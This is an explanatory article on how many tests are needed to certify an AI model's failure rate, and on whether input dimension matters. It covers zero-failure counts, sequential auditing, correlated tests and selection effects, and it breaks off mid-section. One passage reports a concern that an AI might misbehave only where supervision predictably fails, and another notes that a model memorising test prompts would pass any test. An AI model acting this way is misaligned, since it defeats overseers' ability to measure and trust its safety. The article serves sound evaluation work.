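# How many tests it takes to bound an AI model's failure rate, and whether input dimension matters

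## What is being bounded, and what input dimension means

The failure rate of an AI model is the probability that the model produces an unacceptable output on an input drawn from some stated source. Developers and regulators want to know this rate before a model goes into use, and they usually estimate it by running the model on a sample of inputs and counting the failures. The statistical methods are old, but machine learning applies them to large inputs. One image may consist of more than a hundred thousand numbers, and one prompt of several hundred words. Many mathematical problems become intractable as the number of such coordinates grows. Whether testing is one of these problems depends on what the tester wants to claim.

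### A model, a distribution and a failure

The formal set-up used here comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It starts from a set of possible inputs and a distribution D, which gives each input its probability of turning up. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x), and a yes-or-no property C sorts the outputs. If C equals 1 for unacceptable outputs, then f(x) = C(M(x)) is the failure indicator, a function that is 1 on inputs where the model fails and 0 elsewhere. The failure rate p is its average:

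p = Pr[f(x) = 1] = E[f(x)], with x drawn from D.

To test an assistant that answers questions from the public, a tester might draw prompts at random from a log of real conversations, run the assistant on each, and pass the answers to a grader, which marks each answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The grader can be a list of banned words, a second neural network or a panel of human moderators. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows all of these, since its mathematics uses only the mark. A black-box test is one run on one prompt in which the tester sees only the output, and n is the number of such tests.

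Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always took the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by studying models that always take the most likely word. The alternative is to treat the random numbers used to choose words as part of the input. Then f is a fixed function again, and p averages over both prompts and answers.

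A failure rate per prompt is easy to confuse with a failure rate per answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the published safety figures for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The test used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each, and four prompts had at least one flagged answer. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive answers, but Anthropic did not publish enough to calculate the rate per answer. Kaur also objects to speaking of "the" harm rate of a model, because the number depends on how the tester elicits answers, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling. In the notation above, changing D or C changes p, even if the model stays the same.

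Graders make mistakes too. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, then by the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) the grader will mark as harmful a share

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is the fraction of harmful answers it catches and specificity the fraction of harmless ones it lets through. For rare failures the second term takes over. A grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will turn a true rate of 1 in 1,000 into a measured rate of about 1.1%, eleven times too high. There are remedies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimate with its own confidence interval, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures the grader's error rates on a small set of human-labelled answers and builds them into the test. From here on, though, grader error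 is set aside: an answer is harmful if the grader marks it so, and p is the rate of such marks.

The tolerated rate p0 is the upper bound on p that the tester wants to certify. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that setting p0 is a normative decision that belongs to a public authority and should stay separate from the technical job of checking it. Aviation authorities, for example, allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail with probability at most 10^-9 per working hour. Levy and Perl object that no major AI regulation sets a comparable number. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a harm rate of one in a million means about one harmful output every day.

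The other quantity, δ, is an upper limit on the probability that a procedure certifies a model whose p exceeds p0. The procedure's confidence is 1 − δ. The probability comes from the random draw of test inputs, since the model is fixed. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of answering 520 independent prompts without a single harmful answer (520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests). A tester who certified "at most 1 in 1,000" after one clean run of that length would therefore have a δ of about 0.59, compared with the customary 0.05.

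### Three claims that sound alike

"We tested the assistant and it is safe" can mean any of the following.

1. The rate claim: on the distribution that the tester sampled, p is at most p0.
2. The uniform guarantee: the assistant fails on no input at all.
3. The transfer claim: on some other distribution, usually the one the assistant will meet in deployment, p is at most p0.

The uniform guarantee implies both of the others, because a model that never fails has a failure rate of zero on every distribution. Neither of the others implies the uniform guarantee. A rate claim allows any number of failing prompts as long as their total probability under D is small. It also doesn't limit the failure rate on other distributions, as Kaur shows with a short construction in which the model fails exactly on a region A of the input space. If test inputs almost never fall in A and deployment inputs almost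 always do, the tested failure rate is close to 0 and the deployed one is close to 1. The tester needs a further assumption to link the two distributions, and test results alone cannot supply it.

This could plausibly happen with the assistant. Suppose it gives harmful answers only to requests written in a simple cipher. The log of ordinary conversations contains almost no such requests, so the failure rate is well below the claimed bound. But an attacker who discovers the weakness will send only those requests. Wu and Hilton say a main reason to care about very rare failures is that a shift in the inputs, especially one chosen by an adversary, can make them common.

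People disagree about how much testing is enough mostly because they have different claims in mind. Those who say a few hundred clean tests suffice are thinking of a rate claim with p0 around 1%, and they are right (Kaur's figure is 299 prompts, at δ = 0.05). If someone says no feasible amount of testing could suffice, they are probably thinking of the uniform guarantee or an attacker, and may well be right too.

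### Counting the coordinates

Input dimension, written d, is the number of coordinates of an input. It does not refer to the number of parameters in the model or the width of its internal layers.

For an image, the coordinates are the brightness values of its pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. Any one value can be raised or lowered slightly, usually without changing how the image looks.

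For text, the coordinates are token positions, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nazeri and colleagues describe a language model as a function on token sequences of a fixed length, with shorter prompts padded to that length. The dimension d is the length of the sequence, and each coordinate takes one of tens of thousands of values from a finite vocabulary. These values have no natural order, so the word "bank" cannot be increased by one per cent. This matters later because much of the mathematics of high dimensions concerns functions of real numbers that change smoothly.

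With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible prompts, or about 10^470. A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them. Testing every prompt is therefore infeasible, even for much shorter prompts. With 256 brightness levels per value, the picture above is one of roughly 10^362,500 possible images.

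The count also shows how far apart the rate claim and the uniform guarantee are. Suppose all 10^470 prompts are equally likely and the assistant fails on exactly one, so p is 10^-470. To rule out that failure, a rate claim would need a p0 below 10^-470, which is far smaller than aviation's 10^-9.

But a huge input space does not by itself make p hard to measure. Wu and Hilton worked with small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, on inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. Even at the shortest length there are about 10^98 token sequences, though each of their input distributions allows only some of them. To get reference values for their experiments, they ran each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each output appeared. This sample covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but it was enough to find outputs with probabilities down to around 10^-9.

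### Three meanings of accuracy

Testers also misunderstand each other about how accurate a result has to be. A certifier needs only a one-sided bound, the statement that p is at most p0 with confidence 1 − δ. The certifier doesn't need to know whether the true rate is just under p0 or a thousand times lower.

Someone who wants to know the failure rate p itself needs an estimate. They can ask for it to be within an absolute error ε of p, or within a small error relative to p, such as a factor of two. The statistical tool that Levy and Perl recommend reports an absolute margin of error. It calculates the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true mean.

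The differences show up when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is one in a million and the tester runs 10,000 prompts. Almost certainly none of them fails, which gives the tester a valid one-sided bound that p is at most about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. The natural estimate is zero, which has an absolute error of one millionth but a relative error of 100%. The tester would have got the same zero from a model that fails once in 10^10 prompts, or once in 10^20. Wu and Hilton call the sample average uninformative in this range, where p is far below 1/n. The operator cares about the ratio because, for an assistant with a billion queries a day, a rate of 10^-6 means a thousand harmful answers daily and a rate of 10^-8 means ten.

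Wu and Hilton therefore score an estimate by its ratio to the truth. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and want this asymmetry to be adjustable. Underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates raise false alarms and send auditors to the wrong place. Which is worse depends on the deployment. Their loss also stays finite when the estimate is zero, where Wu and Hilton's is infinite.

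The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists low probability estimation as an open problem in *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda for its funding programme, the Alignment Project. AISI uses Wu and Hilton's definition of the problem, which is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. AISI's reason for including it is that an AI system trying to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the few cases where supervision will predictably fail, and a benchmark with a small sample would miss them. It asks for better methods on Wu and Hilton's test problems, and for ways to extend their results to finding the contexts in which a model might act maliciously.

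The wider programme has modest funding. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in February 2026 £27 million for alignment research of all kinds and first grants to 60 projects, with a second round to open that summer. AISI has since said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, and that other academic grants will follow.

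### A theory of high dimensions, and four views of testing

Information-based complexity is the mathematical study of how many values of a function any algorithm needs to solve a continuous problem, such as computing an average, to within an error ε. *Tractability of Multivariate Problems*, by Novak and Woźniakowski, covers functions whose number of variables, d, is in the hundreds or thousands. For some problems, the number of values needed grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε. For many others, it grows exponentially in d even with the best algorithm, which is called the curse of dimensionality.

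To apply the theory to a learned model, one would treat each black-box test as a function value and p as the average to compute. The theorems cover whole classes of functions, typically defined by smoothness or by how much each variable matters, so one would also have to show that the function the network has learned belongs to such a class. It is not obvious that a failure indicator does, because it jumps from 0 to 1.

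People who have thought about testing models hold four main views. The statistician's view is that the input dimension d doesn't matter when tests are random, because the number of tests needed depends only on p0 and δ. Those who want a uniform guarantee answer that the number of tests it requires grows exponentially with d. Others consider both positions beside the point, because test results are weak evidence about a deployment whose inputs differ from the tested ones. And some researchers hope to replace most of the tests with knowledge of the model's internal structure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the possible reduction in tests for programs in general. Certifying a failure rate of 10^-9 with 95% confidence takes about three billion clean runs, but only about three million if a proof already covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, measured by probability.

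## Random testing, where the count depends on the failure rate and not on dimension

The case for plain counting rests on a calculation of a few lines. Suppose an assistant fails on exactly a fraction p0 of the prompts it may receive. A randomly drawn prompt then gets an acceptable answer with probability 1 − p0, and n independent prompts all get acceptable answers with probability (1 − p0)^n. Worse assistants get through even less often. So if a tester certifies only after n clean tests, the chance of certifying a model with p above p0 is at most δ as long as (1 − p0)^n ≤ δ, which means

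n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p0).

This is the zero-failure rule. When p0 is small, ln(1 − p0) is close to −p0, so the required number of tests is about ln(1/δ)/p0. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p0 tests with no failures.

| Tolerated rate p0 | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
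| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Dividing the failure-rate bound p0 by ten multiplies the number of tests required by ten, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies it by only 4.6.

### The step where dimension drops out

Nothing in the table depends on the input dimension d. The derivation uses the inputs only once, in the probability 1 − p0 that a random prompt gets an acceptable answer. The dimension doesn't appear there because p is the total probability of all failing inputs, however many there are. The failing images of a classifier with 150,528 coordinates may be scattered or sit in one compact region, and a random draw hits one of them with probability p in both cases. After grading, the tester has n zeros and ones whose joint distribution depends only on p, so a classifier of tiny black-and-white pictures needs the same 299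 tests as a classifier of full-size colour photographs.

Dimension affects the cost of each test, since a long prompt costs more to run than a short one, but not the number of tests. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats each input to a language model as a vector with a stated number of coordinates, and its upper and lower bounds on the number of tests depend on the error and the confidence but not on the number of coordinates. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same fact. It presents PROVERO, a tool that certifies that at most a chosen share of the slightly altered copies of an image change a network's classification. PROVERO assumes only that the tester can draw independent samples, and it produced certificates for large networks on which exact verification tools had reached no conclusion.

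Choosing prompts carefully can't reduce the count either, as long as the tester knows nothing about where the failures lie. Suppose a rule certifies a model after n clean tests, and the tester can choose the prompts in any way, including by looking at earlier answers. Suppose also that the model is built at random, with each possible prompt independently made a failing prompt with probability just above p0. If no single prompt has much of the probability under D, the model's overall failure rate will almost certainly be above p0, so the rule should reject it. But any n prompts the tester picks will all be clean with probability very close to (1 − p0)^n. If n is smaller than the zero-failure rule requires, that probability is greater than δ, so the rule fails to provide the required confidence on at least some of these models. Information-based complexity has related results on when random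 sampling is the best method for a whole class of functions.

The same expression measures how strong the evidence from a clean run is. A model that never fails is 1/(1 − p0)^n times as likely to produce a clean run as a model that fails at rate p0. For 299 tests and a rate of 1%, the factor is 20. For 520 tests and a rate of 0.1%, it is less than 1.7, which is very weak evidence. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift someone's belief, given how many tests the evaluator can run. Kaur finds that a clean benchmark result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure above a certain harm rate, which can be calculated from the number of tests.

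### Good models that fail the test

The zero-failure rule protects the public from bad models, but it also rejects many good ones. A model with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small rates is about δ raised to the power p/p0. With p0 = 1% and 299 tests, a model with a tenth of the allowed failure rate passes about 74% of the time, and one with half the allowed rate passes only about 22% of the time. A model needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than p0 to pass with 95% probability.

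A tester can soften this by allowing some failures and running more tests. The exact tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound on p is the rate at which a run with k or fewer failures has probability exactly δ. For k = 0 this is the zero-failure rule again. For k = 1 the condition becomes

(1 − p0)^n + n p0 (1 − p0)^(n−1) ≤ δ,

and at 95% confidence the count is about 4.74/p0. Each further failure adds somewhat less than the one before. The table gives the counts for p0 = 1%.

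| Failures allowed | Tests needed (95% confidence) | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% | Chance of passing if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% |

So the 3/p0 tests of the zero-failure rule are likely to certify a model only if its true failure rate is far below p0. If the true rate is between p0/2 and p0, the tester needs several times as many runs to have a decent chance of showing that it is below p0.

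The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts. If a tester plans for 299 clean tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 473 tests to allow for it, the model gets two chances to pass. A model with p = 1% passes this procedure 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% the tester promised.

Many published evaluations use error bars based on the central limit theorem instead of exact bounds. These error bars treat the average of a large sample as normally distributed. If the sample contains no failures, the usual formula gives them a width of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer et al. (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such methods usually underestimate uncertainty dramatically on small test sets, and they recommend alternatives that are just as easy to use. When failures are rare, even a sample of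 several thousand can be too small, because the accuracy of these error bars depends on how many failures the sample contains.

### The cost of an estimate

A tester who wants to know p, and not just to bound it, can start from Hoeffding's inequality. It says that the true rate exceeds the sample average by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

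or 14,979 tests for ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence. A margin on both sides of the estimate takes 18,445. Again there is no d in the formula.

That is about fifty times the 299 tests needed to certify a failure rate below 1%, although both calculations use the value 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality needs more tests because it has to hold for every possible p, including p = 0.5, where the results vary most. When nearly all the results are zeros, the average settles much faster than the inequality guarantees. With 299 tests and no failures, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that p is below 7.1%. As p0 and ε shrink together, the ratio between the two test counts grows without limit, because the zero-failure count grows like 1/p0 and Hoeffding's grows like 1/ε².

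Baluta and colleagues calculate that the straightforward estimate takes over 55 million samples to tell, with 99% confidence, whether a network's failure rate is below 10% or above 10.1%. For one large image network, they estimate that this would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. Part of the count comes from a loose constant in their formula, since Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 9 million samples. They reduce the count by testing hypotheses instead of estimating the rate. Their tool first runs tests that need few samples and can settle clear cases, and it uses many samples only when the rate is close to the threshold.

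The relative uncertainty of an estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester has seen. A margin of 10% either way at 95% confidence requires about 384 failures. Collecting that many takes about 38,000 tests if the failure rate p is 1%, and 384 million if p is one in a million. A tester who doesn't know p can keep testing until the failures reach the target. For rates far below one in a million, plain random testing needs too many tests to be practical, even for finding a first failure.

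### Stopping early

Fixed-size tests waste effort when the answer is obvious halfway through, but stopping as soon as the results seem good enough isn't safe. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation is certain to reject a true hypothesis if they continue long enough. Sequential methods account for these repeated checks.

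The oldest is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945. It compares p0 with a lower rate p1 that a good model should achieve. After each run, the tester updates a ratio, the probability of the results so far under p1 divided by their probability under p0. A clean run multiplies the ratio by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is slightly more than 1, and a failure multiplies it by p1/p0. The tester certifies the model when the ratio passes an upper limit and stops without certifying it when the ratio falls below a lower one.

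In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this test to claims that a model can't do something dangerous. Each trial in which the model shows the capability counts as a failure, and the evaluator wants to conclude that the failure rate is below p0. They report that when the capability is absent, the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees.

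The saving from sequential testing is compatible with the minimum of about 3/p0, because it is relative to a fixed test that tolerates some failures. For example, the design with 1,693 tests and up to ten failures passes a model with p = 0.5% about 77% of the time. By Wald's approximation, a sequential test with the same error probabilities needs about 1,140 runs on average for that model, a third fewer. It can certify a model after roughly 540 clean runs at the earliest, still well above the minimum of 299.

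Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reanalyze published evaluation data. They conclude that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. Running 100 trials with no failures supports an upper bound of only 3% on the failure rate.

Zhou and colleagues go further and let the auditor decide during the test which cases to try next and when to stop. Their method works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each case that the model will perform below a target, at odds that would be fair if it just met the target. If the model meets the target, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the auditor can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and declare with 95% confidence that the model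 falls below the target. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

One experiment used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and simulated models that were worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew in advance where the weakness lay could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who had to learn where to look needed more questions but did far better than those following a fixed sampling plan. A second experiment used a language-model system that extracts social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, above the target of 83%, but on only 58% in the weakest of 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels.

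These small numbers are for finding failures that occur at rates above 10%. Passing a model is harder. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has run the full number of tests fixed in advance. A pass means only that this auditor's strategy found nothing. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weakness. Because the auditor looks for hard cases, the results don't estimate average performance, so they put no bound on p.

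### Dividing up the inputs

Grouping similar inputs can also reduce the number of tests. If a model answers nearly all the easy questions correctly and nearly all the hard ones wrongly, the results within each group hardly vary, so a few tests per group are enough. Cer-Eval, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, searches for such groups during testing. It assigns untested questions to groups according to the tested questions they most resemble, calculates the uncertainty in each group's average, and draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the overall uncertainty. It stops when the total margin of error falls below the level the user set.

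Wang and colleagues compared Cer-Eval, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a baseline that runs every question in the benchmark and calculates the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. On MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the baseline's margin is about one percentage point. Cer-Eval needed 5–10% fewer questions to reach the same margin as the baseline. For a margin one and a half times as wide, it needed 30–40% fewer on MMLU and on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and about 10% fewer on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's written answers with those of a reference model.

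The larger figures are less impressive than they look, because Hoeffding's count is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. A tester who chose the wider margin beforehand could draw a fixed random sample of 44% of the questions and save 56% without any algorithm. Cer-Eval lets the tester change the margin during the test and still have a valid result. In theory, this flexibility requires more tests, through an extra ln ln(1/ε) term in the count.

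*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) also accepts a wider confidence interval in exchange for less computation. It combines sequential testing with stopping rules for common purposes, such as stopping when further tests add little information. On a public leaderboard for models that handle images and text, it reports 80% less computation than a fixed-size evaluation, with an allowance of 2.5 points in the width of the interval. That width is often acceptable for ranking models, but it is of little use for certifying a failure rate of 0.1%.

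Grouping could also help with rare failures if the tester knew which inputs were risky, because most of the tests could then go to those inputs. When a model gets 20% of a benchmark's questions wrong, the tester can soon identify the difficult groups from the results. But when the failure rate is one in 10,000, the first few thousand tests will probably all pass, so the tester can't use them to find the risky groups.

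### A proposed certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl want to use random testing for legal certification. A public authority would set p0 and the range of disturbances that a system must withstand, and the developer would use two existing tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and its extension gRoMA, to show that the system complies.

RoMA starts with a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then uses the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, it tries to make them normal with a Box-Cox transformation. It calculates the probability that a score will cross the failure threshold from the fitted distribution. gRoMA does this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages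 the probabilities and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The bell curve allows RoMA to give a probability for failures that never occurred among the disturbed copies, but the sample can't confirm that the curve is right so far out. Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact counts on small networks of 300 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance. RoMA came within 1% of the true probability in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Agreement within 1% is useful if p0 is 5%, but it doesn't help to distinguish a failure rate of 10^-4 from one of 10^-9.

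The normality assumption often doesn't hold for language models. When the disturbances are typing errors, the scores frequently fail the normality test even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer applies. The estimates can still be close. In one case RoMA estimated 94.44%, and an exhaustive check gave 94.61%. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores pass the test, or counting exhaustively, which is feasible only for small problems.

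Their case study, a camera system for automatic emergency braking with a p0 of 10^-9, describes the procedure but reports no measurements. They note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. Even if RoMA returned a probability of zero for every photograph, a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion tests without a failure for the same rate and confidence, and it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

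Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range. gRoMA examines only inputs that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so its result also leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes. Levy and Perl's two-stage procedure would work just as well with a Clopper-Pearson bound on plain counts.

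### Tests that are not independent

The zero-failure rule multiplies the probabilities of n clean results, which is valid only if the tests are independent. The prompts must also come from the distribution the model will receive in use, which software engineers call the operational profile.

Tests can easily fail to be independent without the tester noticing. If a tester writes 30 harmful requests and has a language model produce ten paraphrases of each, the 300 prompts may provide little more information than the original 30. Independently drawn prompts give independent results if the assistant starts every conversation from a blank state, but they may not if an agent keeps notes from one task to the next.

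Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study correlated failures in safety-critical software. A self-driving car that meets unusual road conditions may make many mistakes in a row, and a program whose internal state has become corrupted may go on failing. Their model has two parameters, the overall failure rate and the probability λ that a failure follows directly on another failure. If λ equals the failure rate, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, with long clean stretches in between, so a clean run is weaker evidence. With p0 = 1% and λ = 0.9, their formula gives about 2,960 clean tests for 95% confidence, compared with 299 for independent tests. If λ is 1, the software either always works or always fails during the test, so a million runs provide no more evidence than one.

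The assessor can learn only a little about λ from a clean run. The longer the run, the stronger the evidence that λ is not below the failure rate. But a long clean run fits software that never fails and software whose failures cluster completely almost equally well, so the assessor also has to rely on prior beliefs. Salako and Zhao ask for a few rough ones and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with them. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor is certain of independence, every clean test adds confidence. If the assessor has some doubt, confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the test cases are too easy or that the checker is missing failures.

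The decline disappears if the assessor thinks the software may be free of faults, which might be reasonable for a simple nuclear plant shutdown system. Confidence then levels off below certainty. An assessor who is 70% sure of perfection and gives a 5% probability to clustering can never be more than about 93% confident, however many clean tests follow. In some cases a few isolated failures even leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they are evidence that failures don't cluster. These figures are worst cases over the beliefs the assessor hasn't specified, and a fuller set of beliefs would give higher ones. But they show that the millions in the last row of the zero-failure table depend on an assumption that a clean run can't confirm.

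### The dimension that does count

There is one more condition, and people break it all the time. The model has to be fixed before the tester draws the sample. Suppose a company has M versions of its assistant, runs all of them on the same n prompts, and certifies one that comes through clean. Each version with a failure rate above p0 has a chance of at most (1 − p0)^n of getting through by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most M(1 − p0)^n. To keep this below δ, the company needs about

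n ≥ ln(M/δ) / p0.

For p0 = 1% and 95% confidence, one version takes 299 tests, 100 versions take 757, and a million versions take 1,673. The count grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, so correcting for selection among many versions takes relatively few extra tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the same Bonferroni correction for evaluators who report on m capabilities at once. With 20 capabilities, each needs 597 clean trials instead of 299. They also derive a variant based on the Simes method.

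M grows faster if a team revises its model after every result and retests it on the same prompts, because M then has to include every version that some sequence of results could have led to. Twenty rounds that each reveal only "pass" or "fail" allow about a million versions, so 1,673 prompts would still be enough. If the team also sees which prompts failed and trains the model on them, the number of possible versions is so large that the bound is useless. A model that has memorised acceptable answers to the test prompts will pass whatever its failure rate is.

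When the tester adjusts continuous quantities to the sample, there are infinitely many versions and ln M no longer makes sense. For some problems the number of adjusted quantities takes its place. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, run a network on n random inputs and fit a region, such as a ball or an ellipse, that contains all n outputs. They want to guarantee that a new output will fall outside the region with probability at most p0. If the whole region lies within a set of safe outputs, p0 is then also a bound on the failure rate. Provided that the fitting problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no false optima to get stuck in, they need

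n ≥ (2/p0)(ln(1/δ) + number of fitted parameters).

The formula applies to any network and any input distribution, and it doesn't depend on the input dimension or on the number or width of the layers. At p0 = 1% and 95% confidence, a region with ten fitted parameters takes 2,600 tests and one with 1,000 takes about 200,600. Only parameters fitted to the test sample count, so even a trillion weights fixed before the test don't increase the number of tests.

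Anderson and Sojoudi demonstrate the method on a small network with five inputs and two outputs. They fit an ellipse with three parameters, two for its centre and one for its size, and choose p0 = 10% and δ = 0.00001, which gives n = 291. But they also calculate the ellipse's proportions and tilt from the same 291 outputs, without counting these as parameters. Strictly speaking, the guarantee holds only if the proportions and tilt come from a separate batch of samples.

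## Failure rates too low to reach by plain testing

Certifying that a model's failure rate is below p0 takes about 3/p0 tests without a failure. That is practical when p0 is 1% (300 tests) but not when p0 is 10^-9 (3 billion tests). Reliability engineers faced this problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone wanted to certify a neural network. Their argument doesn't involve the number of input coordinates, so a program that reads only a few sensors is just as hard to certify if it has to run for a billion hours between failures.

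Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend such requirements as reasonable. Even at aviation's required rate of 10^-9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft may have many equally critical systems. They don't dispute that engineers can build systems this reliable, but they ask how anyone could know that a system is this reliable before it has been in service for a very long time.

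### A million years for one flight computer

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that may fail with probability at most 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester running one copy should expect to wait that long for a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years. Either test would yield only one failure, which is too little data to estimate the true rate well.

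Flight-control software typically reads new inputs about ten times a second. That is 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so the tolerated failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10^-15. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 10^15 inputs in a row without a failure, which would take 3.4 million years to test at normal speed.

Butler and Finelli considered whether faster testing could help. If a program gets only one input an hour in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 32 years. At one input a day, it falls to 16 months. They didn't think this would help with real-time systems, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI model in parallel, which eases the first problem, but they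 still have to check the answers.

Another approach was to extrapolate from the debugging record. Each time a program fails, programmers fix the bug and test again, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate once programmers had fixed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last necessary bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

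Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. When the system's estimated mean time to failure was 289 time units, testers had run it for 22 times that long. When the mean reached 1,054, they had run it for 70 times that mean. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which the curve won't reflect until the program fails again.

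### Backup systems that fail together

Engineers make very reliable hardware from ordinary parts by duplicating them. The same approach can be applied to software by having three teams write the same program separately and using the answer that at least two versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible, so the required rate seems achievable if the failures are independent.

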